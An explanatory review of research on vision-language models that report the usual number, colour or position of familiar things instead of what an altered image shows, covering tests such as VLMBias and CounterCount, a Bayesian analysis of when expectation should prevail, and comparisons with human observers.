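# When vision-language models answer from expectation instead of from the image

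## What does it mean to answer from expectation?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. People use these models to describe photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. Sometimes a model answers from expectation, meaning that its answer fits what pictures of that kind usually show and not the picture it was given. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models of 2025 pictures of familiar animals with an extra leg and asked, "How many legs does this animal have?" For dogs and other mammals, the usual answer was "four". Across all the altered animals, the models gave the right number about 2% of the time, although they made no mistakes on unaltered pictures.

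That question doesn't contain the word "dog" or the number four, so the model must have learned from the picture that the animal is a dog. It got the number of legs from training.

### From pixels to an answer

Most current vision-language models combine an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

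The image encoder is a neural network that takes the picture in small patches and computes a vector for each one, a long list of numbers that represents what is in the patch. The connector, a much smaller network, translates these vectors into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL it also merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one, which shortens the sequence. The result is a row of image tokens. (A token is the unit that a language model processes, in text usually a word or part of a word.)

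The image tokens and the question tokens then go into the language model together. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the language model in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL treats image tokens like any others. Layer by layer, the model mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. It then converts the last vector in the sequence into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for this step. The most probable token becomes the next piece of the answer, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

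The model's answer about the dog depends on whether "four" or "five" ends up with the higher probability. The procedure doesn't require the model to find the legs and count them. Anything that raises the probability of "four" can lead the model to answer "four", including the mere fact that the image tokens indicate a dog.

Knowledge from training can enter at several points. The most obvious source is the language model. Developers usually train it on text before it receives any images or, as Vo and colleagues note, on a mixture of text and images from the start, and the text contains many statements about how many legs animals have. In an extreme case, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) keeps both the encoder and a text-only language model fixed and trains only the connector between them, so anything that language model can recall about dogs' legs came from text.

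Developers often first train the image encoder to match pictures with their captions. A caption is more likely to mention a dog than the number of its legs, so this training plausibly favours recognising the kind of thing over counting its parts. Developers then train the model on questions about images. In Qwen2.5-VL, all three parts change together during this stage. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual scoring rule for such training, which grades the model only on the text it predicts, not on the image tokens. If a training example asks how many legs an ordinary dog has, the rule therefore rewards the answer "four" whether or not the model counted the legs in the image.

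### Prior answers and grounded answers

A model's "prior" is what it expects from its training before it takes a particular image into account. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the prior answer to a question, which this expectation favours, from the grounded answer, which the image supports. If the question is how many legs a dog has, the prior answer is "four". Other papers call the prior answer the canonical or biased answer. The prior and grounded answers agree when the image is factual. A counterfactual image is one that someone has altered so that the prior answer is wrong, for example by adding a fifth leg to the dog.

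Wang and colleagues describe two ways a model can arrive at a leg count. It can recognise the animal and recall how many legs that animal normally has, or it can locate the visible legs and count them. Both methods give "two" for an ordinary peacock, but only counting gives "three" for a peacock with three legs. So correct answers about ordinary animals, however many, don't show whether a model is counting or recalling.

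*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how far scores on factual images can mislead. Of the sixteen models compared, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the best score on factual images, 96.9%. On counterfactual versions it scored 47.5%, well behind the 64.6% of Gemma-4-31B, a freely downloadable model from Google. The altered pictures were not hard to read, since people got 97.5% of them right. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "parrot" with "animal", hardly changed the results. Recognising the parrot in the picture seems to be enough to bring in the expectation.

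Most tests assume that every model has the same prior answer. That is reasonable for the number of legs on a dog, but in *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between models on prior answers fell below 80%. They therefore ask each model the question without the image first, and treat the reply as that model's own prior answer. One of their pictures shows a boy's written answer of 110 to an arithmetic problem whose correct answer is 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the models they tried reported 114. Asking without the image detects expectations prompted by the wording of the question, but misses those that depend on recognising what is pictured. For example, "How many legs does this animal have?" has no particular prior answer without a picture of the animal.

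### When expectation should win

One could object that none of this is an error. Five-legged dogs are extremely rare and pictures are often unclear, so a sensible observer would also lean towards "four".

Researchers who study human vision have long made a similar point. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (Yuille and Kersten, 2026) describes seeing as working backwards from an image to the state of the world that produced it. The image alone often leaves several possibilities open. A circular outline could come from a ball, a disc or the end of a cylinder. Prior knowledge favours the ball because it is a common shape and looks much the same from every side.

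Bayes' rule specifies how much such knowledge should count. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds between two answers before seeing the picture. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this picture if the first answer is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after seeing the picture.

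To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that before we look at a photograph of a dog, four legs are 1,000 times as probable as five. The photograph is blurred, and a dark streak beside the dog's hind legs could be a leg or a shadow. If such a streak is ten times as probable with a five-legged dog as with a four-legged one, the odds in favour of "four" fall from 1,000:1 to 100:1, and "four" is still about 99% probable. Now suppose instead that the photograph clearly shows five separate legs and five paws, and that such a picture is a million times as probable with a five-legged dog. The odds of "four" against "five" become 1,000:1,000,000, or 1:1,000, and "five" is 99.9% probable.

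The objection is right about the blurred photograph. An observer who answers "four" there is reasoning well, even if this dog turns out to have five legs. But the objection fails for the clear photograph, where answering "four" means overriding evidence that ought to settle the matter. Even with a stronger expectation, such as prior odds of 100,000 to 1 in favor of "four", the clear photograph would leave "five" ten times as probable as "four".

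The best answer also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Yuille and Kersten treat Bayes' rule as part of decision theory, in which the best answer is the one with the lowest expected loss. If all mistakes are equally bad, that is the most probable answer. But if an inspector is checking a picture of a machine part, and missing a defect is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the inspector should flag the part even when the odds are 100 to 1 against a defect.

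Real models partly follow Bayes' rule. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, recoloured objects in photographs, turning a banana purple for example, and then drained the colour from the whole picture in steps. They asked six models "What color is the banana inside the box?" and the same question with "object" in place of "banana". At full colour, naming the object made the models 6 to 12% less likely to report the colour in the picture. By the fourth step of draining, the reduction had grown to between 10 and 36%, though one model did not follow the trend. Under Bayes' rule, the reduction should grow as the colour fades. A reduction of 6 to 12% when the colour is plainly visible is harder to justify, but Xie and Alanwar could not determine how far it departs from the ideal because their calculation of the ideal answer failed a calibration check.

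Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, found a similar gradual shift when a picture and a written passage supported different answers. The more they blurred the picture, the more the models favoured the passage. They predicted these preferences using Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, which adds the prior, the evidence from the text and the evidence from the image instead of multiplying them. They also fitted separate weights for the text and the image. The formula accounted for between 69% and 86% of the variation in four models' preferences. An ideal observer would need no such weights, and Barua and colleagues do not claim that the models are optimal. They also did not vary the models' expectations separately from the evidence, so their result is more informative about how models combine text and image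 than about how strongly a prior affects their answers.

### Errors that are easy to confuse with it

A model may also miscount because it cannot make out the picture. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, 2024) was an early test of this. Four models of the time averaged 58% on plain drawings of lines, circles and coloured paths. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) notes that such simple graphics leave a model no expectation to rely on. Newer models still fail at comparable tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), six frontier models each counted tangled loops in five pictures and got every picture wrong, while three people got them all right. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), counting was the weakest ability tested, and models averaged 16% on it with three tries at each question.

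Expectation cannot explain failures to count the loops in a tangle, because nobody expects a tangle to have a particular number of loops. With familiar objects, the spread of wrong answers helps identify the cause. Poor perception should scatter them over several numbers, whereas expectation concentrates them on the usual number. The two problems can also combine, because a model that perceives an animal's legs poorly has only weak evidence of how many there are, and Bayes' rule then gives the prior more weight.

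Researchers say a model hallucinates when it reports something that is not in the picture. Hallucination overlaps with answering from expectation, but the two are different. POPE, a widely used test for hallucination, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is present. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes a version in which the absent objects are ones that commonly appear alongside what the picture does contain. A model might, for instance, report a fork on a table that holds only a plate and a knife, and expectation may well cause that mistake. But a model can also answer from expectation without adding anything to the scene, as when it answers "four" and leaves out a leg that is there.

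Contamination means that a model's training data contained the questions or answers of a test. Suppose a test asks for the speed limit on a road, and the model was trained on that same photograph and its answer. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) proposes changing the image so that the right answer changes too. A model that has memorised the item will tend to give the old limit. This error resembles the one with the five-legged dog, because both models give an answer that was right for a different picture. But the contaminated model memorised only one item, so it would lose its advantage on a photograph of another road. An expectation about dogs applies to every dog, including the ones that Vo and colleagues generated specially for their test.

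Finally, a model may rely on misleading text in the prompt. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture with three waterlilies. The model answered correctly when asked how many there were, but when asked to "describe the four waterlilies", it described four. The false number came from the user, whereas Vo and colleagues' question about the dog's legs contains no number. They chose neutral wording because many earlier tests had put the false claim in the question, which made it unclear whether the picture or the wording had misled the model.

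Following text over an image can be reasonable. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) applies the Bayesian standard, under which a clear document should outweigh an image that the model can barely make out, but a clear image should not lose to a document that merely asserts the opposite. The paper also shows that a model's answer can match a false text even when the model isn't following the text. Its test pairs, for example, a photograph of a cat whose text mentions a dog with a photograph of a dog whose text mentions a cat. A model that follows the text will answer "dog" and then "cat", while a model that favours one of the two concepts will give the same answer both times. A test with only one photograph from each pair could not distinguish these behaviours. LLaVA-1.6, an older open model, followed the text on 40.9% of such pairs and stuck to one concept on 40.6%.

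## What do models report when a familiar thing is altered?

The five-legged dogs come from VLMBias, a test by Vo and colleagues. They took things that almost everyone recognises, changed the number of one of their parts, and asked models to count that part. Later in 2026, Alzahrani and colleagues did much the same in CounterCount, with newer models and a wider range of objects. Both teams found that models often give the prior answer, but models did so almost twice as often in VLMBias as in CounterCount.

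### Seven kinds of altered picture

VLMBias covers seven kinds of picture, or domains. For the animal domain, Vo and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known animals with clearly visible legs. Google's image generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, drew each animal from the side and then added a leg in the middle of its body, with four attempts at each addition. The researchers reviewed the results and kept one good picture per animal if it clearly showed exactly one extra leg. This left 91 animals, of which 68 were mammals with five legs and 23 were birds with three.

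The researchers had to check the generated images by hand because image generators also tend to draw the usual number. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its badge, it often drew four.

VLMBias includes altered logos from three car makers and two shoe brands, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. In early trials, some models, including o4-mini, could count the four stripes when the logo stood alone on a white background. The researchers wanted a harder task, so they put the logos where people normally see them, on cars and on athletes' shoes. Because these conditions favour answering from expectation, the results don't estimate how often models do so in everyday use.

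The other five domains use pictures drawn by computer code. The first has national flags with one star or stripe too many or too few. The second has chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) boards set up for the start of a game, with one piece missing or replaced by another. The third has empty chess, xiangqi, Go and Sudoku boards with an extra or missing row or column. The fourth has optical illusions, half of them modified so that the well-known answer is false, and the fifth has grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern. The whole set has 464 different pictures, each at three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images. Size made little difference to the scores, which averaged 15% for the smallest version and 18% for the largest.

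Vo and colleagues worded each counting question in two neutral ways, as a question and as an instruction such as "Count the legs of this animal." Before using the altered pictures, they checked that the models knew the subjects. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They showed these models 66 unaltered pictures and asked what each one was and how many of the relevant parts it had. For the illusions, they asked the models for the name, the standard question and its standard answer. All five models answered everything correctly. Vo and colleagues did not run this check on the patterned grids because they had invented them, so no model could have known them from training.

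### What five models answered

On the altered pictures the five models averaged 17.05%, with little between the best (o4-mini, 20.25%) and the worst (GPT-4.1, 13.88%).

Low accuracy alone doesn't show why a model fails, so Vo and colleagues fixed the prior answer to each question in advance and measured how often the models gave it. They call this the bias rate, and it is a share of all answers to counterfactual images, not only the wrong ones. In VLMBias the bias rate averaged 75.70%, while all other mistakes made up just 7.25% of answers.

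| Domain | Alteration | Right answers | Prior answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | Stripes, rings or other elements changed | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
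| Optical illusions | Well-known answer made false in half the pictures | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The average gives each domain equal weight, but the last two domains differ from the rest. In the grids, the expectation comes from the neighbouring cells rather than from training, and the models also made many mistakes (34%) that did not match the neighbours. The illusion questions need only a yes or no, and half of those pictures are unmodified. Without these two domains, average accuracy falls to 9.2% and the bias rate rises to 87.5%. The overall averages therefore understate how strongly these five models favoured the prior answer when familiar things had an unusual number of parts.

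Most of the alterations change a number by one, which makes it hard to tell recall from a miscount. All five models reported 13 stripes on an American flag that had 14. They may have recalled the usual number, but a model that counted and skipped a stripe would also report 13. Flags with something missing help to separate the two explanations. All five models reported 12 stars on a European Union flag that had 11, whereas skipping a star would have given 10. Miscounting could explain both results only if the models counted one stripe too few on the American flag and one star too many on the European Union flag, reaching the usual number each time.

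The score of about 50% on the illusions could come from guessing or from reciting textbook answers. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one of them and small circles surround the other. The textbook answer to "Are the two red circles equal in size?" is "yes". In the modified version, the circles differ in size, so the right answer is "no". A model that always answered "yes" would get every original right and every modified version wrong, for an average of 50%. Random guessing would produce about the same average, but with a score of about 50% on both the originals and the modified versions.

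The models scored 78.02% on the originals and 23.74% on the modified versions, which looks much more like reciting. Since practically every answer was either "yes" or "no", a wrong answer to a modified illusion is a textbook answer. The models thus gave the textbook answer to 78% of the originals and about 76% of the modified versions, so changing the picture had almost no effect on what they said. (For the illusions, the "prior answers" column in the table is simply the share of wrong answers across both versions.)

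Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers also seem to have depended only slightly on the picture, even though it did better on the modified illusions (65.91%) than on the originals (42.68%). By the same conversion, it gave the textbook answer to 43% of the originals and 34% of the modified versions. It recited that answer less than the other models did.

Vo and colleagues also asked each model yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right about all the original images and 25.11% of the altered ones. Vo and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models cannot tell the two apart, but it is weaker evidence than the counting results. The right answer was always "yes" for an original and "no" for an altered image, so a model that says "yes" to everything would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered images. Alzahrani and colleagues left yes-or-no questions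 out of CounterCount because vision-language models tend to answer "yes". The question about the animal also mentions the usual number, which Vo and colleagues were careful to leave out of the counting questions.

The models mostly repeated their wrong counts when tested again. Vo and colleagues ran the whole test five times with o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, 93% of a model's five answers to a question agreed with one another, but at least one of the five was right for only 27% of questions. Asked to rate their confidence, the models gave an average of 91%.

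OpenAI's GPT-5, released later in 2025, scored higher, averaging 30.72%. More than half of its gain over the five earlier models came from one domain, the chess and xiangqi pieces, where it scored 84.72%. It scored only 4.76% on the animals. xAI's Grok 4 did no better than the older models.

Results were similar in a separate counting test. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered correctly for 93.2% of the original pictures but only 15.1% of the altered ones. For 84.5% of the altered pictures, it gave the answer expected from the familiar version. Claude Sonnet 4 and two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, each did this for between 74% and 86% of the altered pictures.

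### Small numbers and matched pairs

Some tasks in VLMBias are difficult for reasons unrelated to expectation. Models generally count less accurately as numbers grow, and a chessboard holds 32 pieces at the start of a game, while a Go board has 19 lines each way. Alzahrani and colleagues designed CounterCount to avoid this problem by mostly using small numbers, which a model should usually count correctly if it tries.

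CounterCount consists of 554 pairs of pictures. For each pair, Google's image generator Nano Banana made an ordinary picture and then a version with a different number of one part. The pairs cover 379 subjects and 228 kinds of part. The alterations are often larger than those in VLMBias. For example, a giraffe has five heads, a cottage has three chimneys instead of one, and a gecko has one leg. The generator kept the viewpoint, lighting and background the same, and people checked every pair and had failures redone. Because the two pictures in a pair differ in little besides the altered part, a difference between their scores is unlikely to come from a more crowded scene or an odd camera angle.

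The main version of the test offers four answers in random order, always including the right one and the one that would be right if the subject were unaltered. For a parrot with four legs instead of two, the options are two, three, four and five. A second version has the model complete a sentence in its own words. Both versions name the subject ("this parrot"), unlike VLMBias, but naming it hardly affects the results.

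Alzahrani and colleagues tested sixteen models. Fourteen were open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both from the summer of 2026. In the main runs they switched reasoning off and limited each reply to 128 tokens, so the results show how the models answer without working through the problem first. Reasoning helped by about four points in the four open models that the team also ran with it on.

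The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the factual images to 49.5% on the altered ones, and every model's accuracy dropped. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, respectively. On the altered images, both commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, scored below Gemma-4-31B, the best open model.

The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong answer for 11.4%, so 77% of their mistakes were the usual number. A model that chose at random among the three wrong options would pick the usual number only a third of the time. When the models had to complete a sentence instead of choosing from a list, they were correct on 46.8% of the altered images and gave the usual number for 39.3%, so the list did not create the effect by reminding them of the usual number.

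Removing parts misled the models much more than adding them did. The bias rate was 64% to 67% when the altered picture had fewer parts than usual, and 22% to 36% when it had more. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. Relying more on expectation may also be reasonable when a part is missing. A third ear is visible evidence against the usual number, but a cat with three visible legs could have a fourth behind the others, so by Bayes' rule the expectation should count for more. This reasoning applies only to parts that could be hidden, so it would not justify reporting two eyes on a Hello Kitty with one.

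The gap between the two tests is harder to explain. In VLMBias, adding one leg to an animal produced the prior answer 94% of the time, while in CounterCount no size of addition produced it more than 36% of the time. CounterCount tested models about a year newer, used different objects, and offered a choice of answers. Nobody has varied these things one at a time, and the bias rate depends on the pictures and questions as much as on the model, so the two figures do not establish that models improved over the year.

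### How often do models recall instead of looking?

CounterCount's pairs allow a rough estimate of how often models recall the usual number instead of counting. Alzahrani and colleagues do not make this estimate, and it assumes a deliberately simple account of how a model answers.

Suppose that on a share *r* of the questions, the model recognises the subject and recalls the usual number. On the remaining questions it looks at the parts and counts them, and it gets the count right with probability *a*. Recalling gives the right answer on a factual image and the prior answer on a counterfactual one. Counting works equally well on both. Then:

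accuracy on factual images = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*

accuracy on counterfactual images = (1 − *r*) × *a*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *r*, so accuracy should fall by *r* between the factual and the counterfactual images. The bias rate should also equal *r*, because each recalled answer to an altered picture is a prior answer. In CounterCount, accuracy fell by 42.1 percentage points and the bias rate was 39.1%. On this account, the models recalled the usual number on about two questions in five.

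If the models answered from memory on 39.1% of questions and counted on the other 60.9%, they must have counted correctly 81% of the time to get 49.5% of the altered images right. The same calculation for the factual images gives 86%. A small change to the assumptions would close this gap. Counting may well be slightly harder on the altered images, because many of them have more parts. Accuracy on these images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

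The calculation also assumes that a miscount never lands on the usual number. With only four options, some surely do. If miscounts spread evenly over the three wrong options, the 11.4% that landed on two of them imply another 5.7% that landed on the usual number, which would lower *r* to about 33%. The calculation further assumes that models recall equally often on both kinds of picture, although a giraffe with five heads might prompt a closer look.

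The close match between the drop in accuracy (42.1 points) and the share of prior answers (39.1%) is not strong evidence that models switch between recalling and counting. The two figures differ by the rate of other wrong answers on counterfactual images (11.4%) minus the rate of all wrong answers on factual images (8.4%). The match therefore shows only that ordinary mistakes are about equally common on both kinds of image. A model that took account of the parts in every picture, but gave the prior answer whenever its expectation outweighed the visual evidence, would produce the same match. For that model, 39% would be the share of questions on which expectation was stronger, not the share on which it ignored the image. Counts of right and wrong answers can't show which description is correct.

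Still, *r* is useful for comparing tests. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5's counting accuracy fell by 78.1 points and its bias rate was 84.5%, which would mean that it answered from memory about four times in five.

### Would people say "four" too?

People also see what they expect to see, and might well miss a dog's fifth leg at a glance. Vo and colleagues tested this with 78 volunteers. Each saw ten animals, five of which had an extra leg. Each time, they read the question, saw the animal for a fixed time and then chose an answer without time pressure.

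| Viewing time | Right about altered animals | Usual number for altered animals | Right about ordinary animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.0% | 34.4% | 93.3% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.0% | 17.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 second | 82.9% | 14.3% | 97.9% |
| 2 seconds | 93.8% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Five models | 2.1% | 94.1% | 100% |

The objection is partly right, because people also fell back on what they knew when they had little time to look. After seeing an image for a fifth of a second, they gave the usual number for about a third of the altered animals, and these answers made up more than two thirds of their mistakes. But they stopped doing this once they had more time, and even at the shortest viewing time they were far more accurate than the models. A model has no real equivalent of viewing time, since the image tokens stay available while it produces its answer, so the two-second row is, if anything,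 the fairer comparison.

CounterCount presents its human score of 97.5% with too little caution. The score comes from the majority vote of 25 people on each picture, while each model gave a single answer. Voting removes most individual mistakes. Even if each person were right only 70% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority of 25 would be right about 98% of the time.

These people had also passed a trial that required at least 87.5% correct answers, and six of its ten pictures were altered. They were probably much better than 70%, but they also knew to expect altered pictures. A single person without this preparation would presumably score somewhat lower, which would narrow the 48-point gap between people and models. The gap is unlikely to close, because the volunteers in the other study answered individually, without a qualifying trial, and reached 94% after two seconds.

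Vo and colleagues timed people only on animal legs, so the other domains of VLMBias have no human score to compare with the models' scores. The difficulty probably varies a lot between domains. The models never gave the right number of lines on an altered Go board, but a person would also have to count carefully to notice 20 lines instead of 19. Someone who knows the game and has lost count could reasonably guess 19. A high bias rate on such boards could therefore reflect poor perception followed by a reasonable guess. CounterCount is better evidence here because people answered nearly all of its questions correctly, while the models still gave the usual number for 39% of the altered pictures.

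The pictures are also artificial. An image generator might draw the extra leg slightly wrong, in a way that people overlook and models cannot make out. High scores on the generated factual images don't rule this out, since a model can get those right from memory. The drawings made by code are better evidence against it, because they involve no image generator and the models did as badly on the game boards as on the animals.

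Vo and colleagues found no consistent sign that models do unusually well or badly on pictures from their own maker's generator. The altered animals came from Google's generator, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the usual number for every one of them, but so did Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The logos came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and on these OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a bias rate of 89%, compared with 98% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

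None of this shows how models treat photographs of real oddities, such as a three-legged dog in a park. Alzahrani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that natural photographs almost never come in pairs that differ in only one part.

### The newest models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results on altered pictures for any of the current leading models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4), so we don't know how they would answer the question about the five-legged dog. The most recent commercial models with such results are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

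The newest models are good at ordinary counting. *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), run by the computer-vision company Roboflow and last updated in November, includes questions such as how many screws are in a labelled bin, how many capsules remain in a blister pack and how many workers are on a building site. Claude Fable 5.2 got 92.8% right when allowed to reason at length. With little reasoning, Gemini 4 Neon got 92.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol got 88.3%, which rose to 90.1% with more reasoning. The top two scores are too close to rank because they differ by less than the results vary between runs.

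Such scores are a poor guide to how the models would handle altered pictures. The number of screws in a bin is hard to guess, so a model has little choice but to look. In VLMBias, GPT-5 had no trouble with chess pieces but still got almost every animal wrong. The ordinary counting scores would become useful if someone ran the newest models on CounterCount. A low result there would be hard to blame on an inability to count, since the same models can count 22 capsules in a packet.

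## Which features give way to expectation, and which hold?

VLMBias and CounterCount mostly tested counting, and the models often gave the usual number instead of the one in the image. But a model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog will usually identify a blue strawberry as blue. Accuracy on other features falls between the two, though comparisons are rough because researchers have used different pictures, models and questions for each feature.

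### Colour

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured photographs of everyday objects for a test called Visual CounterFact. Each object had a well-known colour and appeared on a white background. For each one, they picked a common colour to which LLaVA-NeXT, an older open model, assigned a low probability. They shifted the hue inside the object's outline, which preserved its texture and shading. This produced 575 pairs of pictures, such as a red strawberry and a blue one.

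Three open models answered questions like "What color is this strawberry?" They answered correctly for 82% to 84% of the recoloured objects, compared with 82% to 87% of the originals. No model's accuracy dropped by more than 4.2 points, and most mistakes involved similar shades, such as gold and orange. If we apply the same simple calculation as for CounterCount, these models relied on the usual colour for at most about 4% of questions, compared with about 40% for numbers.

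Expectation affected answers about colour more in a test by Wang and colleagues. They chose six animals with distinctive colours, including flamingos and frogs, and used an image generator to show each one in the colours of the other five. Qwen3-VL-32B, a newer and larger model, named the right colour for 91.7% of the ordinary animals but 70.0% of the recoloured ones. The animals stood in natural scenery, and the six answer options always included the usual colour. Either could have strengthened the expectation, but nobody has tested them separately.

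Models also make the opposite mistake. Golovanevsky and colleagues showed the three models recoloured objects and asked about the whole kind, as in "What color are most strawberries?" The models were right only 38% to 47% of the time, and often gave the colour in the picture instead. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five open models and 469 of the recoloured objects, asking "What color is a strawberry usually?"

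| Model | Right with an ordinary picture | Right with a recoloured picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 95.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 95.7% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7% | 21.7% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7% | 32.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0% | 44.6% |

The word "usually" makes the question hard to misread, so "blue" is wrong. The models probably know that strawberries are red, but their high scores with ordinary pictures don't prove it, since they could have read "red" off the photograph. The larger model did better in both families that included two sizes, but even the best model was wrong almost half the time.

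Given this second mistake, good scores on colour may show only that a model names whatever colour it sees, regardless of the question, and not that it sensibly weighs evidence against expectation. Such a model will do well when asked about the strawberry in the picture and badly when asked about strawberries in general.

### Size, shape, direction and position

Visual CounterFact also covers size. Golovanevsky and colleagues took pairs of objects whose real sizes differ at least tenfold and reversed their relative sizes, so that a fly appears larger than a strawberry. Both objects stand on a dashed line, which prevents a model from treating the smaller one as further away. The three models answered questions about the objects in the picture correctly 82% to 94% of the time, 4 to 8 percentage points less often than with the normal sizes. Each model lost more accuracy on size than on colour,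 but the losses were small.

Wang and colleagues tested more features with a single model, which allows a better comparison between features. They also tested each skill on plain drawings of shapes, where the model has no familiar object to recall. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-32B with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Feature | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures | Plain shapes |
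|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of an animal | 91.7% | 70.0% | 100% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 96.3% | about 77% | 100% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 83.2% | 41.2% | 80.8% |
| Direction an object faces | 93.3% | 45.9% | 78.2% |
| Number of an animal's legs | about 68% | 4.2% | 93.8% |

(The two scores for traffic signs come from a slightly different run, in which the model always gave its most probable answer. It was right about 86.4% of all the signs in that run. Half of them were altered, which puts its score on those at about 77%.)

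The model noticed changes in shape about as reliably as changes in colour. For example, it could usually tell when a stop sign was a diamond instead of an octagon. It answered from expectation much more often when position or direction had been changed, although neither involves counting.

The result for direction is hard to interpret. In every altered picture the object faces up or down, while in the ordinary pictures it always faces forwards, backwards, left or right. The model may therefore be biased against answering "up" or "down" about anything, whatever it expects of the particular object. Wang and colleagues also replaced the pictures with short captions, such as "A girl carrying an umbrella." From the caption alone, the model correctly guessed 42.1% of the ordinary directions but only 2.7% of the unusual ones. Random guessing among the six options would get 16.7% of each. The model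 could use the options correctly, because it was right about 78.2% of the plain shapes, which faced all six ways.

Poor perception probably explains some of the position errors. The model made mistakes on almost a fifth of the plain shapes, so it may have had only weak evidence to counter its expectation.

Four other models of similar size were also weakest on legs, except Qwen3.5-27B, which did slightly worse on direction (28.3%) than on legs (30.0%), counting ordinary and altered pictures together. But it got the direction right for only 15.0% of the plain shapes, so its low direction score on photographs is weak evidence that it answered from expectation.

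### Things that belong in the scene

Expectation can also lead a model to report objects that aren't in the picture, such as a fork on a table that holds only a plate and a knife. Researchers have measured such mistakes since 2018, when Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are missing from the picture. In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The absent objects it asks about are random, common in general, or related to what the picture shows. Models of the time made more mistakes on the common and related objects than on the random ones. Since none of these objects were in the picture, the difference suggests that the models were answering from expectation.

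CHAIR and POPE detect only invented objects. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models replace something unusual with the normal version, such as reporting five fingers on a six-fingered hand. It has 300 pairs of generated pictures, split equally among unusual numbers, unusual relations (a mouse hunting a cat, a whale in a fish tank) and unusual attributes (a blue banana, transparent wood).

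Eight models from 2025 and early 2026 answered a yes-or-no question and a multiple-choice question about each picture. The multiple-choice options always included the usual answer. The table averages the eight models' published scores. We calculate how often a model gave the usual answer by multiplying its error rate by the share of its errors that matched that answer.

| What is unusual | Right, multiple choice | Usual answer given, multiple choice | Drop from ordinary pictures, multiple choice | Drop from ordinary pictures, yes or no |
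|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 65.1% | 30.7% | 28.8 points | 14.2 points |
| Numbers | 62.1% | 24.6% | 26.4 points | 15.3 points |
| Relations | 73.6% | 20.3% | 21.9 points | 19.7 points |

The models gave the usual answer more often for attributes than for numbers, so the averages don't clearly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that numbers cause the most persistent problems. The ranking of features also depends on the type of question, with relations showing the smallest drop in multiple choice and the largest in yes-or-no questions.

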